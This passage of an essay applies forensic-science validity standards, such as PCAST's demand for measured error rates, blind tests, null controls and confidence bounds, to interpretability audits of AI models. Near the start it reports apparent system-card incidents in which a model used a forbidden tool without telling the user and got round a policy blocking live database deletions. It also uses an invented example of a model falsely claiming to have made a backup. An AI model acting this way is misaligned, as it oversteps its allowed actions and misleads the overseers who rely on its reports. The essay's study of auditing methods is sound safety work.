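Most of these are presence claims, and Anthropic does not assert in any of them that a model has a particular hidden aim. The wording can still go further than the evidence. During internal use, Opus 5 once fetched a web page with the command-line program curl, which its instructions forbade, and did not tell the user. In the main text, Anthropic writes that NLA descriptions "suggest" the model was speculating about how a grader would see this and had some awareness of being deceptive. The figure's caption says the descriptions "show" the speculation and that the model "is also aware" of the deception. The evidence is the same in both places, but a reader who looks only at the figure gets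 a more certain version.

In another case, Opus 5 tried to delete rows from a live database. A policy blocked the attempt, and the model used a workaround. NLA descriptions from just before this suggested that the model represented the user as having already approved, although no user had. To say that the model went ahead because of this representation is a causal claim, and Anthropic does not report changing the representation to see whether the model would then have stopped.

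Anthropic found these cases by giving a Claude-based investigator the NLA and asking it to look for differences between the model's internals and its stated reasoning. The investigator worked on transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them. This is a reasonable way to find interesting examples, but it cannot show how common they are, or how often the NLA would mention a grader in a harmless conversation.

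Using Claude at several stages creates another problem. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier card, warns that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. The agreement between the two dentists about Robert Lee Stinson's teeth had a similar weakness. Human review helps, but probably less when reviewers start from themes Claude has chosen.

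Release decisions seem to have depended little on any single interpretability finding. When Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Opus 5 as very low, it discussed training, covert abilities, behaviour during internal use and the realism of its tests. It did not mention the NLA results, although they form part of the wider alignment assessment that it cited. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because of greater uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

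### Leads and proof

PCAST set its criteria for evidence in court, not for investigations. Detectives can follow an anonymous tip or a hunch because whatever they find must still be sound evidence on its own. A method too weak to establish what happened can therefore still help decide where to look. The same distinction works for interpretability, provided the auditor keeps track of whether each finding is being used as a lead or as evidence.

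Anthropic mostly uses a probe as a source of leads in its protection against cyber misuse of Opus 5. The probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which decides whether to block the conversation. However, the second model also considers the probe's verdict, so a mistaken flag still has some influence on the decision. This may be a sensible compromise when a mistake results in a refused request, but an auditor confirming a finding about a model needs a more independent check.

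Suppose an auditor runs a probe for concealment over 20,000 conversations from a model's internal trial. The model concealed something from the user in 40 of them, though the auditor does not know this. The probe flags 32 of the 40 (a sensitivity of 80 percent) and wrongly flags about 200 of the others (a false positive rate of 1 percent). These numbers are invented. One of the roughly 232 flagged conversations concerns a deleted database table.

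The flag is an excellent lead because it cuts the auditor's reading from 20,000 conversations to 232, and about one in seven of those contains real concealment, compared with one in 500 overall. If the flag is wrong, the auditor has wasted perhaps an hour. But it would be poor proof, because an auditor who reported concealment in every flagged conversation without reading any would be wrong about six times in seven.

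Now suppose the auditor reads the conversation and checks the server's records. The model had told the user that it backed up the table before deleting it, and the records show no backup. This proves the statement was false. The evidence would be equally good if the auditor had picked the conversation at random, so the auditor no longer needs the probe to support that conclusion.

The records do not show why the model made the false statement, since it may have lost track of which steps it had completed. The probe result is some evidence of deliberate concealment, but how much depends on whether the probe can distinguish concealment from honest mistakes about deleted data. Showing that the model generally aims to hide its deletions would require a pattern across many conversations, including some in which hiding them did not help with the task.

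Following up a lead can also introduce bias. A reviewer who knows that a probe flagged a conversation may read it with suspicion, much as a hair examiner may expect a suspect's hair to match. The auditor can reduce this bias by mixing in conversations the probe did not flag and hiding from the reviewer which are which. This also gives the auditor a chance to find cases the probe missed.

An absence claim is hard to use as a lead because a clean result gives the auditor nothing in particular to examine. In the example, the probe left 19,768 conversations unflagged, and eight of them contained real concealment. If the auditor reads only the flagged conversations and reports that the rest are clean, the auditor is using the probe as proof for all 19,768. A developer who cites a clean search of a model's internals as a reason to release the model is also using the search as proof.

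## Checking whether the method has been shown to work

An auditor who wants to use an interpretability finding as proof needs to know how often the method behind it gives the right answer. PCAST's term for this in forensic comparison is foundational validity, which a method has if empirical studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate at levels that suit its intended use. The method need not be perfect. One that gives a false match one time in fifty can still help a jury, provided the expert tells them the error rate.

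### What PCAST requires

PCAST defines its three terms narrowly:

- A method is repeatable if the same examiner, with known probability, gets the same result from samples from the same sources.
- It is reproducible if different examiners, with known probability, get the same result from the same samples.
- It is accurate if examiners, with known probabilities, get the right answer both for samples that share a source and for samples that don't.

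Repeatability and reproducibility are worth little without accuracy. If a bathroom scale always reads three kilos too high, repeated weighings of the same person will agree, whoever reads the scale, but they will all be wrong.

To meet this standard, a method needs a consistent procedure for finding the features in each sample, comparing them and deciding whether they are similar enough to declare a match. PCAST calls the criterion for declaring a match the matching rule. Examiners miss real matches if the rule is too strict and declare false ones if it is too lax. Several independent studies must also have measured the method's false positive rate and sensitivity. PCAST quotes Judge John Potter, who wrote in a 1991 DNA case that without such figures jurors cannot know whether the matching pattern is as ordinary as a portrait having two eyes or "as unique as the Mona Lisa".

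How researchers can establish a method's validity depends on how much judgement it involves. In an objective method, such as the usual analysis of DNA from one person, each step is defined so precisely and quantitatively that a machine, or a person using little or no judgement, could carry it out. Researchers can check such a method one step at a time. They can also distinguish false positives caused by coincidental matches between different people from those caused by human or technical failures, such as mixed-up samples. In DNA work, these failures may be hundreds of times more common than coincidental matches.

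In a subjective method, an important step depends on the examiner's judgement, which nobody can check separately because it happens in the examiner's head. PCAST therefore accepts only black-box studies as evidence that such a method works. In these studies, many examiners judge many samples, and the researchers, who know the true answers, count the mistakes. PCAST prefers objective methods where they exist, and points out that courts relied on police officers' descriptions of a drunk person's behaviour and breath until chemical tests replaced them.

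### The verdicts on seven methods

| Method | Type | PCAST's verdict in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture of two | Objective | Valid |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Subjective in its early form, objective in newer software | Early form not valid; some software valid within a limited range |
| Bite marks | Subjective | Far from valid, with poor prospects |
| Fingerprints from crime scenes | Subjective | Valid, but with a substantial false positive rate |
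| Firearm marks | Subjective | Not yet valid, with only one suitable study |
| Shoeprints, when tied to an individual shoe | Subjective | Not valid, with no suitable study |
| Hair under the microscope | Subjective | Not shown to be valid by the studies the Justice Department cited |

Fingerprint comparison met PCAST's standard even though it depends on judgement, because its practitioners had responded to the 2009 report by testing themselves. Firearm examiners had one good study, but PCAST wanted at least a second to show that the result was reproducible. An interpretability method that relies on an analyst's reading could therefore pass if someone measured how often analysts' readings were correct.

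On the day PCAST published these verdicts, the Justice Department objected that PCAST had overlooked many published studies. PCAST invited the department and others to name them. Twenty-six parties replied and cited more than 400 papers, most of which PCAST had already reviewed. In an addendum, PCAST (2017) reported that the department had eventually said it had no more studies to offer. PCAST left its verdicts unchanged.

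### Why experience and good practice are not enough

A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the bureau's error rate was one in 11 million. The FBI had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of only one mistake. PCAST points out that he had assumed every mistake had come to light. The bureau's own studies later suggested a rate of one in several hundred.

PCAST accepts that a surgeon may be able to judge from experience whether another doctor acted properly in an operation. But it objects to judging from memory how often two different guns leave similar marks, just as it did with shoeprints. Training is even weaker evidence that a method works, since people can train in one that doesn't.

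PCAST also says that professional societies, certification, accreditation, peer-reviewed articles, written protocols and codes of ethics cannot stand in for measured accuracy, and notes that pseudoscientific disciplines have them too. A written standard can even hide the lack of a measurement. The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners allowed its members to conclude that two marks had a common origin when the marks were in "sufficient agreement". It defined this as agreement so close that it was a "practical impossibility" for another tool to have made the mark. PCAST called this definition circular. The FBI Laboratory replied that practical impossibility was the certitude that exists when there is sufficient agreement, which is circular in the same way.

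PCAST held that testing is the only evidence that can show how reliable a subjective method is. Many forensic organisations told PCAST that they valued testing but thought there were other ways to establish a method's validity. Some seemed to regard testing as the best of several kinds of evidence. According to the PCAST addendum, none of the organisations named an alternative. Research on how fingerprints vary, or an examiner's long experience, may be a reason to think that a method could work, but testing is still needed to find out whether it does.

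A committee on fingerprint standards argued that forensic examiners should be able to rely on experience and judgement when there is no established evidence, as doctors often do when treating patients. PCAST rejected the comparison because a doctor acts with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and because no rule of evidence requires a doctor's decisions to come from reliable principles and methods.

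Outside a courtroom, the second reason does not apply to an AI auditor, but the first still does, because most people affected by a released model never agreed to rely on the auditor's hunch. The comparison with medicine also supports untested methods less than the committee supposed. PCAST had already noted in its main report that medicine routinely measures and reports error rates, and that nobody objects to this for blood matching before a transfusion.

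An interpretability researcher may have experience labelling thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder. They may also have followed good practice by publishing in a respected venue and releasing the code, which lets others repeat the work. But if nobody told the researcher which labels were wrong, their labelling may not have become more accurate with experience.

### Computed steps and judged steps

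PCAST wrote about physical evidence, so applying its two categories to neural networks extends its argument. Most interpretability methods mix the two. In circuit analysis, for example, a researcher looks for a small set of components that together produce one behaviour. The researcher typically uses activation patching to score each component by its effect on the output, then keeps those with large scores.

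| Method | What a program computes | What an analyst decides |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations, the trained classifier and its score on each new prompt | Which prompts to train on and how to label them, which layer and threshold to use, what the probe is detecting |
| Sparse autoencoder | The list of features and how strongly each responds to a text | How many features to allow, which ones to report |
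| Circuit analysis | The change in output for each component | Which prompts to compare, how to measure the output, where to set the cut-off, what the components do together |
| Written interpretation of a feature | The passages that activate the feature most strongly | What those passages have in common and what to call it |

A probe comes closest to being objective. Once its developers have fixed the training prompts, the layer and the threshold, anyone who runs it on the same activations gets the same answer, and its error rates are easy to measure on prompts with known labels. The step from "this probe separates these two sets of prompts" to "this probe detects that the model knows it is in a test" remains subjective.

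Circuit analysis produces numerical results, but they depend on the analyst's choices. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* warns that how the output is measured, for instance as raw scores or as probabilities, can reverse which components look most important. Two careful analysts could therefore find different circuits in the same model. A matching rule in PCAST's sense would fix the prompts, the measure and the cut-off in advance.

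Written interpretations are the most subjective, even when a language model writes them. PCAST's definition of an objective method allows for automation, but it also requires steps in standardised, quantifiable detail. Nobody can write down the rule by which a language model decides that forty passages are all about concealment, even if it gives the same answer each time. It therefore makes sense to test the model as one would test a human examiner, by giving it features whose meaning the testers know and counting the wrong descriptions.

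### Running the method where there is nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for the likelihood that some would look significant by chance.

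The salmon was a null control, a case in which any finding must be false. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability methods can also produce false findings. The usual null control in interpretability is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper collects studies in which researchers obtained plausible explanations from such networks using probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that even causal abstraction, which uses interventions to match a network to a simpler algorithm, can produce explanations for a random network.

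They also ran three experiments with probes. In the first, they trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an early language model, and then did the same with 20 copies of BERT that had random weights. The probes on the real BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish them from the probes on the random copies at any layer. The gap between them widened towards the later layers.

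The second experiment was about parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, and the real model beat the random copies only in its middle layers. In the third, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small model called Pythia-160m. In its final layers, the trained model clearly outperformed copies in which the researchers had randomised everything after the first step, which converts words into numbers. The control therefore eliminated some findings but not others, as a useful control should.

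A probe can detect a film review's sentiment from the activations of an untrained network, probably because random weights still transform the same word in the same way each time. A review containing "dreadful" produces different activations from one containing "superb", and the probe is trained to detect the difference. Its success is therefore some evidence about the reviews and the probe, but very little about the network.

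The same check would work for the auditors' probe for safety tests. Suppose, as an invented example, that they train it on a set of prompts, half tests and half ordinary requests, and it correctly sorts 86 percent of new prompts. They then make 20 copies of the model with random weights and train a separate probe on each. Finally, they train a probe on the real model with the "test" and "ordinary" labels shuffled, so that the labels no longer indicate which prompts are tests.

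| What the auditors run | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Probe on the real model, shuffled labels | 51% |
| Probes on 20 random copies, average | 78% |
| Probe on the best of the 20 random copies | 84% |
| Probe on the real model | 86% |

The shuffled labels show that the probe's score does not come from a flaw in the scoring, such as test prompts that also appear in the training set. The random copies are more informative, because a probe on them already scores 28 points above guessing. The probe on the trained model scores 36 points above guessing, which leaves 8 points that might reflect something the model learned.

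To judge whether 8 points could be luck, Méloux and colleagues use the formula

*p* = (1 + *n*) / (*B* + 1),

where *B* is the number of random copies and *n* is the number that score at least as high as the real model. Here *n* is 0 and *B* is 20, so *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is just below the conventional limit of 0.05. If a single random copy had reached 86 percent, *p* would have been 2/21, or about 0.095, and the auditors could not have claimed a significant result. With 20 copies they can never get below 0.048, however good the probe is. They would need at least 99 copies to reach 0.01.

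The auditors must also treat the random copies exactly as they treated the real model. If they tried the probe on twelve layers and reported only the best one, they should also take the best of twelve layers from each random copy. If two of the 20 copies then reach 86 percent, *p* rises to 3/21, or about 0.14, and the result is no longer statistically significant. Treating the copies the same way matters even more for a sparse autoencoder, where an analyst may pick one striking feature from many thousands.

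Null controls can let false findings through. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) presents a procedure for finding which kinds of question a model gets wrong, without looking inside the model. The procedure compares each apparent pattern with "decoys" made by shuffling the labels, then checks any that pass against fresh examples. In one set of simulations with 41 candidate patterns, none of them real, it still reported at least one pattern in 8.5 percent of audits, compared with 1.4 percent for a standard statistical correction. In a separate run, using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut the procedure's rate from 8.4 to 3.7 percent.

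In the same simulations, Repantis and colleagues planted a real pattern that raised the error rate by 15 percentage points, and their procedure found it in fewer than 10 percent of trials. Reaching a detection rate of about 80 percent required a difference of 36 to 47 points, depending on the setup. A null control doesn't support an absence claim because it measures only false alarms, not how many real patterns the method misses.

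Random weights are also an easy comparison to beat, and Méloux and colleagues call correcting such errors a very low bar. The test is about as difficult as asking a hair examiner to tell hair from fishing line. In the example, training could have made the model better at representing formal language, and the probe would then beat the random copies even if the model did not represent being in a test. The auditors really want the false positive rate on fully trained models that lack the property in question. Still, the random control takes little compute for a small model, and auditors can dismiss a finding that fails it without further discussion.

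### When more than one explanation fits

In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues published an explanation of how a neural network performed a particular task. The next year, Stander and colleagues published a contradictory explanation of the same mechanism. Both papers had passed peer review and seemed credible. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* reports that a third paper, by Wu and colleagues in 2025, reconciled the two. Each had been partly right, but their results could not be compared directly because their experimental methods differed.

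In PCAST's terms, this is a failure of reproducibility, since two groups examined the same mechanism and reported different results. One case doesn't show how often such disagreements occur, and the field corrected itself within about two years, much faster than bite-mark analysis did. But an official who had read only the first paper in 2023 would have had no reason to doubt it. Peer reviewers could see that each paper's reasoning was sound, but they couldn't tell from that whether its conclusion was true.

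Méloux and colleagues think the deeper cause of many such disagreements is non-identifiability, the statistical term for when the available data are consistent with more than one answer. Suppose a model has two separate routes to refusing a dangerous request, A and B, and either one is enough. A circuit containing only A reproduces the refusals perfectly, as does one containing only B. One team could find A and another B, and both could run every standard check and still publish incompatible accounts of how the model refuses. Exhaustive searches of very small networks have found many rival explanations for a single behaviour.

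If this is right, greater care won't always settle the matter. Méloux and colleagues suggest asking narrower questions and reporting the whole range of explanations that fit, much as a clinical trial reports a confidence interval. They call their statistical framework tentative, and nobody has yet worked out which of the questions auditors care about are identifiable.

How much this harms an audit depends on the claim. PCAST observes that a feature can help narrow down a source without being unique, as long as someone has measured how often the method identifies the wrong source. Similarly, a probe that flags concealment may have low error rates even if there are three rival explanations of how the model conceals things, and an auditor can use the flag without choosing between them. But an auditor can't ignore rival explanations when the claim is that the model conceals things because it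 is pursuing a certain goal, since an explanation that fits the data equally well might involve no goal.

### Whether internal access removes the need for testing

Unlike a forensic examiner, an interpretability researcher can see every number in the network, change any of them and run the network again. One could argue that this makes scored tests unnecessary, because the researcher observes the mechanism directly instead of guessing at it from traces. PCAST's rules partly support this argument, since they allow researchers to validate an objective method step by step.

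PCAST heard a similar argument about DNA. In 2016, a judge in a New York murder case excluded evidence from software that interprets mixtures of several people's DNA, because its validity had not been tested enough. Two competing programs had given different results on whether a sample contained a tiny amount of the defendant's DNA. PCAST invited the developers, John Buckleton and Mark Perlin, to discuss how to establish when such software is reliable. Buckleton agreed it needed testing on different kinds of mixture. Perlin said testing was unnecessary, because it was mathematically impossible for his program's approach to implicate the wrong person.

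The approach calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the DNA result is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if he did not. PCAST agreed that the mathematics was sound. But to calculate those probabilities, a program must assume, for example, how often the copying process creates false signals and how often a real signal fails to appear. If these assumptions are wrong, the answer will be wrong even if the mathematics is right. PCAST therefore held that only tests on a variety of samples could show whether the program worked. Two programs of this kind had just disagreed about one sample, which tends to support PCAST's view.

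The arithmetic in interpretability is also exact, but interpreting the results requires assumptions. An auditor who patches activations assumes that the altered network still works much as it normally does. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* warns that the prompts used for patching can push a network into states it would not otherwise reach, making a component look important when it isn't. The auditor also assumes that the chosen prompts represent the behaviour in general and that the label on the altered pattern is correct.

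An auditor who intervenes on a model has stronger evidence than Perlin had, because the auditor has observed what happened, whereas Perlin had calculated what should follow from his assumptions. Suppose that replacing one component's activations on 200 prompts raises the refusal rate from 20 to 45 percent. Méloux and colleagues explain that the size of this effect has a single correct value once the model, the inputs and the intervention are fixed. The auditor can report the effect without any black-box study, and another auditor with access to the model can check it in an afternoon.

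The claim that this component is where the model decides to refuse goes further, and the experiment does not settle it. With the two routes described earlier, switching off either A or B changes nothing because the other takes over. An auditor who tests one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, although switching off both would stop all the refusals. McGrath and colleagues found this kind of compensation in real networks in 2023 and named it the hydra effect. An auditor could also wrongly conclude that a component matters, because patching can activate a route that the model doesn't normally use.

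Testing every combination of components is impractical, since even 40 components have about a trillion combinations. An auditor can instead measure how often people who follow a given procedure reach the right conclusion about a mechanism that somebody already knows. Auditors with internal access still need this kind of scored test, although that access changes what the test should cover.

The committee on fingerprint standards raised a better objection. It agreed that black-box studies were necessary but feared that they would use up the limited money for research into what examiners do, and so delay the move to objective methods. PCAST largely accepted this for fingerprint analysis, whose accuracy researchers had already measured. If a method was untested, PCAST said, practitioners could either test it before testifying or stop testifying and work on an objective replacement. Interpretability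 researchers have the same choice. Many would reasonably prefer to work on a replacement, but they would then have to stop using the current method as evidence of a model's safety, though they could still use it to find leads.

### Whether reporting guidelines would help

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes that researchers agree on guidelines for their experiments and refine them on a public platform, where anyone could post critiques, failed replications and partial results. It cites MIAME, a biology standard that lists the minimum a paper must report about a certain kind of gene experiment so that others can interpret and repeat it. Such guidelines may sound like another professional standard used in place of a measurement, as firearm examiners used "sufficient agreement".

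That worry is partly justified. A paper can disclose its prompts, code and assumptions and still reach a false conclusion. Complete reporting mainly helps with reproducibility. If the two contradictory papers had described their methods in a common format, someone might have noticed sooner that the results were not comparable, but the format would not have shown which paper was right.

Several of the proposed guidelines go beyond disclosure and call for tests of a kind that the firearm examiners' standard did not include. Under one, researchers should run their method on random models or scrambled labels and confirm that the result gets worse. Under another, they should evaluate on random or complete sets of data and report the cases where the explanation failed. Under a third, those who say that a feature represents a concept should measure its sensitivity by checking how often it fails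 to activate when the concept is present.

The paper also warns that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. It recommends treating the guidelines as one consideration among many, and not trusting such a system until researchers have tested and refined it in practice. The paper claims less for the guidelines than certified bite-mark examiners claimed for their training, but people may soon forget its warning once a developer can write "meets community guidelines" in a system card.

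Audits could require every interpretability finding to come with the method's false positive rate and sensitivity, the study that measured each, and a plain statement if no such study exists. In that case, auditors should treat the finding only as a lead. Microscopic hair comparison shows why admitting the gap is not enough. The hair examiners' standards committee readily acknowledged to PCAST that nobody knew the method's error rate, but said this did not make the discipline any less scientific. PCAST replied that the missing error rate was the central issue.

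## Designing a blind test and computing its error rate

The usefulness of a black-box study's error rate depends on the details of the study's design. The same examiners can appear to be wrong three times as often, or even a hundred times as often, depending on which samples they receive and how the researchers score "I can't tell" answers.

### Tests of fingerprint examiners

In 2011, FBI scientists and their collaborators published the first study designed to measure the accuracy of latent fingerprint comparison. A latent print is the partial, often smudged mark a finger leaves at a crime scene. The researchers assembled 744 pairs, each with one latent print and one print from a known finger. Both prints came from the same finger in 520 pairs and from different fingers in the other 224. To make those 224 difficult, the researchers searched a database of 58 million fingerprints for each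 latent print and chose one of the closest wrong candidates, much as a police search could turn up an innocent person.

Each of 169 examiners judged 100 pairs of prints and could answer "identification", "exclusion" or "inconclusive". PCAST counts six false identifications among 3,628 conclusive answers on pairs from different fingers, a false positive rate of 0.17 percent, or 1 in 604. It reports a sensitivity of 92.5 percent.

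Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners on 25 pairs each, about seven months after their first test. The examiners repeated 89.1 percent of their identifications and 90.1 percent of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became inconclusive. The retest produced no false identifications in 476 conclusive answers on different-finger pairs, according to PCAST, although in four cases the examiner had wrongly matched the same pair the first time. At least some of the false matches were therefore lapses that a second look could correct.

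A 2014 study by the Miami-Dade police found a much higher false positive rate, with 42 false identifications in 995 conclusive answers, or 1 in 24. In 35 of the 42, the examiner seemed to have made a clerical error. Excluding those would reduce the rate to 0.7 percent, but PCAST objected to dropping mistakes after seeing the results, and a clerical error in a real case can also lead to a wrongful conviction.

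The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* reports a later test of the same kind on palm prints, in which 226 examiners made 12,279 decisions, with a false positive rate of 0.7 percent and a false negative rate of 9.5 percent. Examiners evidently prefer missing a true match to declaring a false one.

### Tests of firearm examiners

The US Department of Energy's Ames Laboratory completed the first properly designed study of firearm comparison in 2014. The study used cartridge cases, the metal shells that hold the powder and that a pistol marks as it fires. The researchers bought 25 new Ruger pistols and gave each of 218 examiners 15 problems. Each problem had one questioned case and three cases from a known pistol. The examiners did not know that the known pistol had fired the questioned case in five of the problems and a different pistol had fired it in the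 other ten.

On the different-source problems, the examiners gave 1,421 correct eliminations, 735 inconclusive answers and 22 false matches. Five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches.

Ames and the FBI then ran a larger study with 173 examiners. Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021) describe how they made it harder in *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1*. They used steel ammunition, which many examiners think takes marks less well than brass. Most of the guns also had barrels and slides that the factory had made one after another. The same cutting tool can leave shared marks on such parts, and an examiner may mistake these for marks unique to one gun.

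The examiners reported 20,130 comparisons, of which 8,640 measured accuracy. They made 20 false matches on 2,842 pairs of bullets from different guns and 26 on 2,835 such pairs of cartridge cases. To measure repeatability, the researchers relabelled 5,700 comparisons and sent them back to 105 of the same examiners. To measure reproducibility, they sent 5,790 to different examiners. Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, complained that the analyses of these two rounds were still unpublished although courts across the country were already using them. Without those analyses, a judge could see how often the examiners were wrong but not how often an examiner would give a different answer the next time.

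### Three error rates from the same answers

The false positive rate in these studies depends heavily on how researchers treat inconclusive answers. Readers can calculate the rate in three ways from the published counts for samples from different guns.

| Inconclusive answers | Cartridge cases, 2014 | Cartridge cases, larger study | Bullets, larger study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 22 / 1,443 = 1.5% | 26 / 1,401 = 1.9% | 20 / 981 = 2.0% |
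| Counted as correct | 22 / 2,178 = 1.0% | 26 / 2,835 = 0.9% | 20 / 2,842 = 0.7% |
| Counted as errors | 757 / 2,178 = 34.8% | 1,460 / 2,835 = 51.5% | 1,881 / 2,842 = 66.2% |

Bullet comparison looks like the most accurate of the three if inconclusive answers count as correct, and the least accurate under either of the other scoring methods.

PCAST excludes inconclusive answers when calculating error rates, because evidence against a defendant normally comes from an examination that reached a conclusion. It gives the hypothetical example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive answers, ten false matches and no correct answers in 1,000 tests. Dividing the false matches by all 1,000 tests gives an error rate of 1 percent, although every conclusion the method reached was wrong.

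Nearly all researchers who run black-box studies effectively count inconclusive answers as correct, by including them in the total but not among the errors. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), the FBI scientists who published the larger study's accuracy results in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, defend this practice. They point out that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about the true source and so cannot be wrong about it. Fired bullets often carry too few marks to support a conclusion, and an examiner who admits this is guarding against a false match.

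Some researchers would count inconclusive answers as errors of the method, though not of the individual examiner, because every pair in the study has a true answer that the examiner did not give. Collaborative Testing Services, which supplies proficiency tests to laboratories, scored inconclusive answers as errors until about 1998. Khan and Carriquiry, citing a trial transcript, say high error rates in firearms tests seem to have been part of the reason it stopped.

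The 66 percent figure is a poor guide to how far a jury should trust a declared match. It measures how often the method fails to clear the wrong gun, which matters to that gun's innocent owner. The choice between the other two calculations is closer. Excluding inconclusive answers penalizes examiners whose laboratories forbid them to eliminate a gun because of differences in fine marks, as 7 percent of examiners in the larger study reported. It drops many of their sound judgements from the calculation but keeps any false matches. But including inconclusive answers in the total rewards caution that examiners may show only during a test. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* acknowledges that researchers have little information about how much similarity examiners demand in real cases.

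Calculations of the weight of a match must treat inconclusive answers the same way in sensitivity and the false positive rate. In the larger study, examiners identified 1,076 of 1,405 matching bullet pairs, a sensitivity of 76.6 percent. Dividing this by the false positive rate of 0.70 percent gives 109 for *B*, the ratio that determines how far a match should shift the odds. Leaving inconclusive answers out of both rates raises sensitivity to 96.3 percent and the false positive rate to 2.04 percent, which lowers *B* to 47.

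The two values of *B* are consistent. Examiners reached a conclusion on 80 percent of matching pairs and only 35 percent of non-matching ones, so reaching a conclusion is itself some evidence that a pair matches. The 47 measures the further evidence from the examiner's finding of a match. A report that paired the 96.3 percent with the 0.70 percent would make the evidence look stronger than either calculation supports.

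### The upper confidence bound

A study that finds no errors has not shown that the error rate is zero. Suppose the true rate is *p*. The chance that a single test produces no error is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* independent tests all do so is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95 percent confidence bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For *n* = 100, 0.05^(1/100) is about 0.970, so *p* is about 0.030, or 3 percent. If the true error rate were higher, a run of 100 tests would be error-free less than 5 percent of the time.

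| Tests, all without error | Error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

When a study does find errors, the bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing that many errors or fewer is 5 percent. There is no short formula for it, but free calculators can compute it. The 2014 firearms study had 22 false matches in 1,443 conclusive answers, so its bound is 2.2 percent, or 1 in 46. The bound for the FBI's fingerprint study is 1 in 306. PCAST wants juries to hear these figures because underestimating a false positive rate is more dangerous than overestimating it. It accepts several ways of calculating the bound, which produce results between 1.9 and 3.2 percent for 100 tests without an error.

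An audit tool can make no errors in a small blind test and still have a high error rate. If a tool examines 20 models with no hidden behaviour and flags none of them, its false positive rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, the testers would need 299 such models and no false alarms. The same arithmetic applies to missed behaviours, so a tool that finds the hidden behaviour in all 20 test models might still miss one in seven.

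All these figures assume that the tests are independent, which is rarely quite true. *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (2019) warns that simple estimates are inadequate when answers depend on one another, as they do in black-box studies. If a few careless examiners make most of the mistakes, the result depends on how many of them happened to volunteer. Chumbley and colleagues therefore used a model in which each examiner has a different error rate. For bullets, the model gave an average false positive rate of 0.66 percent, with a two-sided 95 percent confidence interval of 0.31 to 1.42 percent. Treating all the answers as independent would have given a narrower interval, roughly 0.4 to 1.1 percent.

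PCAST used the simpler calculation for the 2014 study, in which five people made almost all the errors, so its bound of 2.2 percent is probably somewhat too low. The problem could be much worse for audit tools. Running a thousand prompts on one test model is like firing a thousand bullets from one gun, and the results are weak evidence of how the tool would perform on another model.

### Closed sets and linked answers

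Several often-cited firearms studies used a closed set, meaning every questioned bullet or cartridge case came from one of the guns the examiner had samples from. An examiner can get a perfect score on such a test by choosing the closest gun every time. In a real case, the gun that was used may never have been recovered, so the closest one may belong to an innocent person.

Examiners in four closed-set studies gave 10,205 correct answers, 23 inconclusive ones and two false matches. They could have worked out that the set was closed without being told. In one study, the researchers acknowledged that participants could have guessed this from the answer sheet, and each easy match would have strengthened the guess.

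In another Miami-Dade study, 165 examiners had to assign 15 samples to a set of pistols. The test was partly open because two of the samples came from a pistol missing from the set. On those two, examiners gave 188 eliminations, 138 inconclusive answers and four false matches, which is a false positive rate of 2.1 percent among conclusive answers.

PCAST concluded that closed-set studies had understated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers by more than 100-fold. By its own counts, the false positive rate in those studies was about 106 times lower than in the partly open study and 78 times lower than in the 2014 Ames study. The studies used different guns and examiners, so the exact multiple matters little, but no plausible difference in the examiners' skill would explain a gap that large.

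A test of an audit tool can be closed too. If auditors receive ten models and a list of ten hidden behaviours, one for each model, they can work out some of the answers by elimination. They also never have to judge that a model has no hidden behaviour, and an absence claim depends on that judgement.

When examiners compare every item in a batch with every other, they can also infer some answers from others. If bullets A and B match, bullet C must match both or neither. The director of the Defense Forensic Science Center, which helped fund the 2014 study, compared such tests to a sudoku puzzle, where early answers help fill in later ones.

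Comparing every item in a batch with every other also produces many comparisons but little evidence. In a 2005 FBI study, examiners made 704 comparisons of samples from different guns with no false matches, but they reached a conclusion on only 18 and called the other 97 percent inconclusive. Even if those 18 had been independent, the upper bound on the false positive rate would have been 15 percent.

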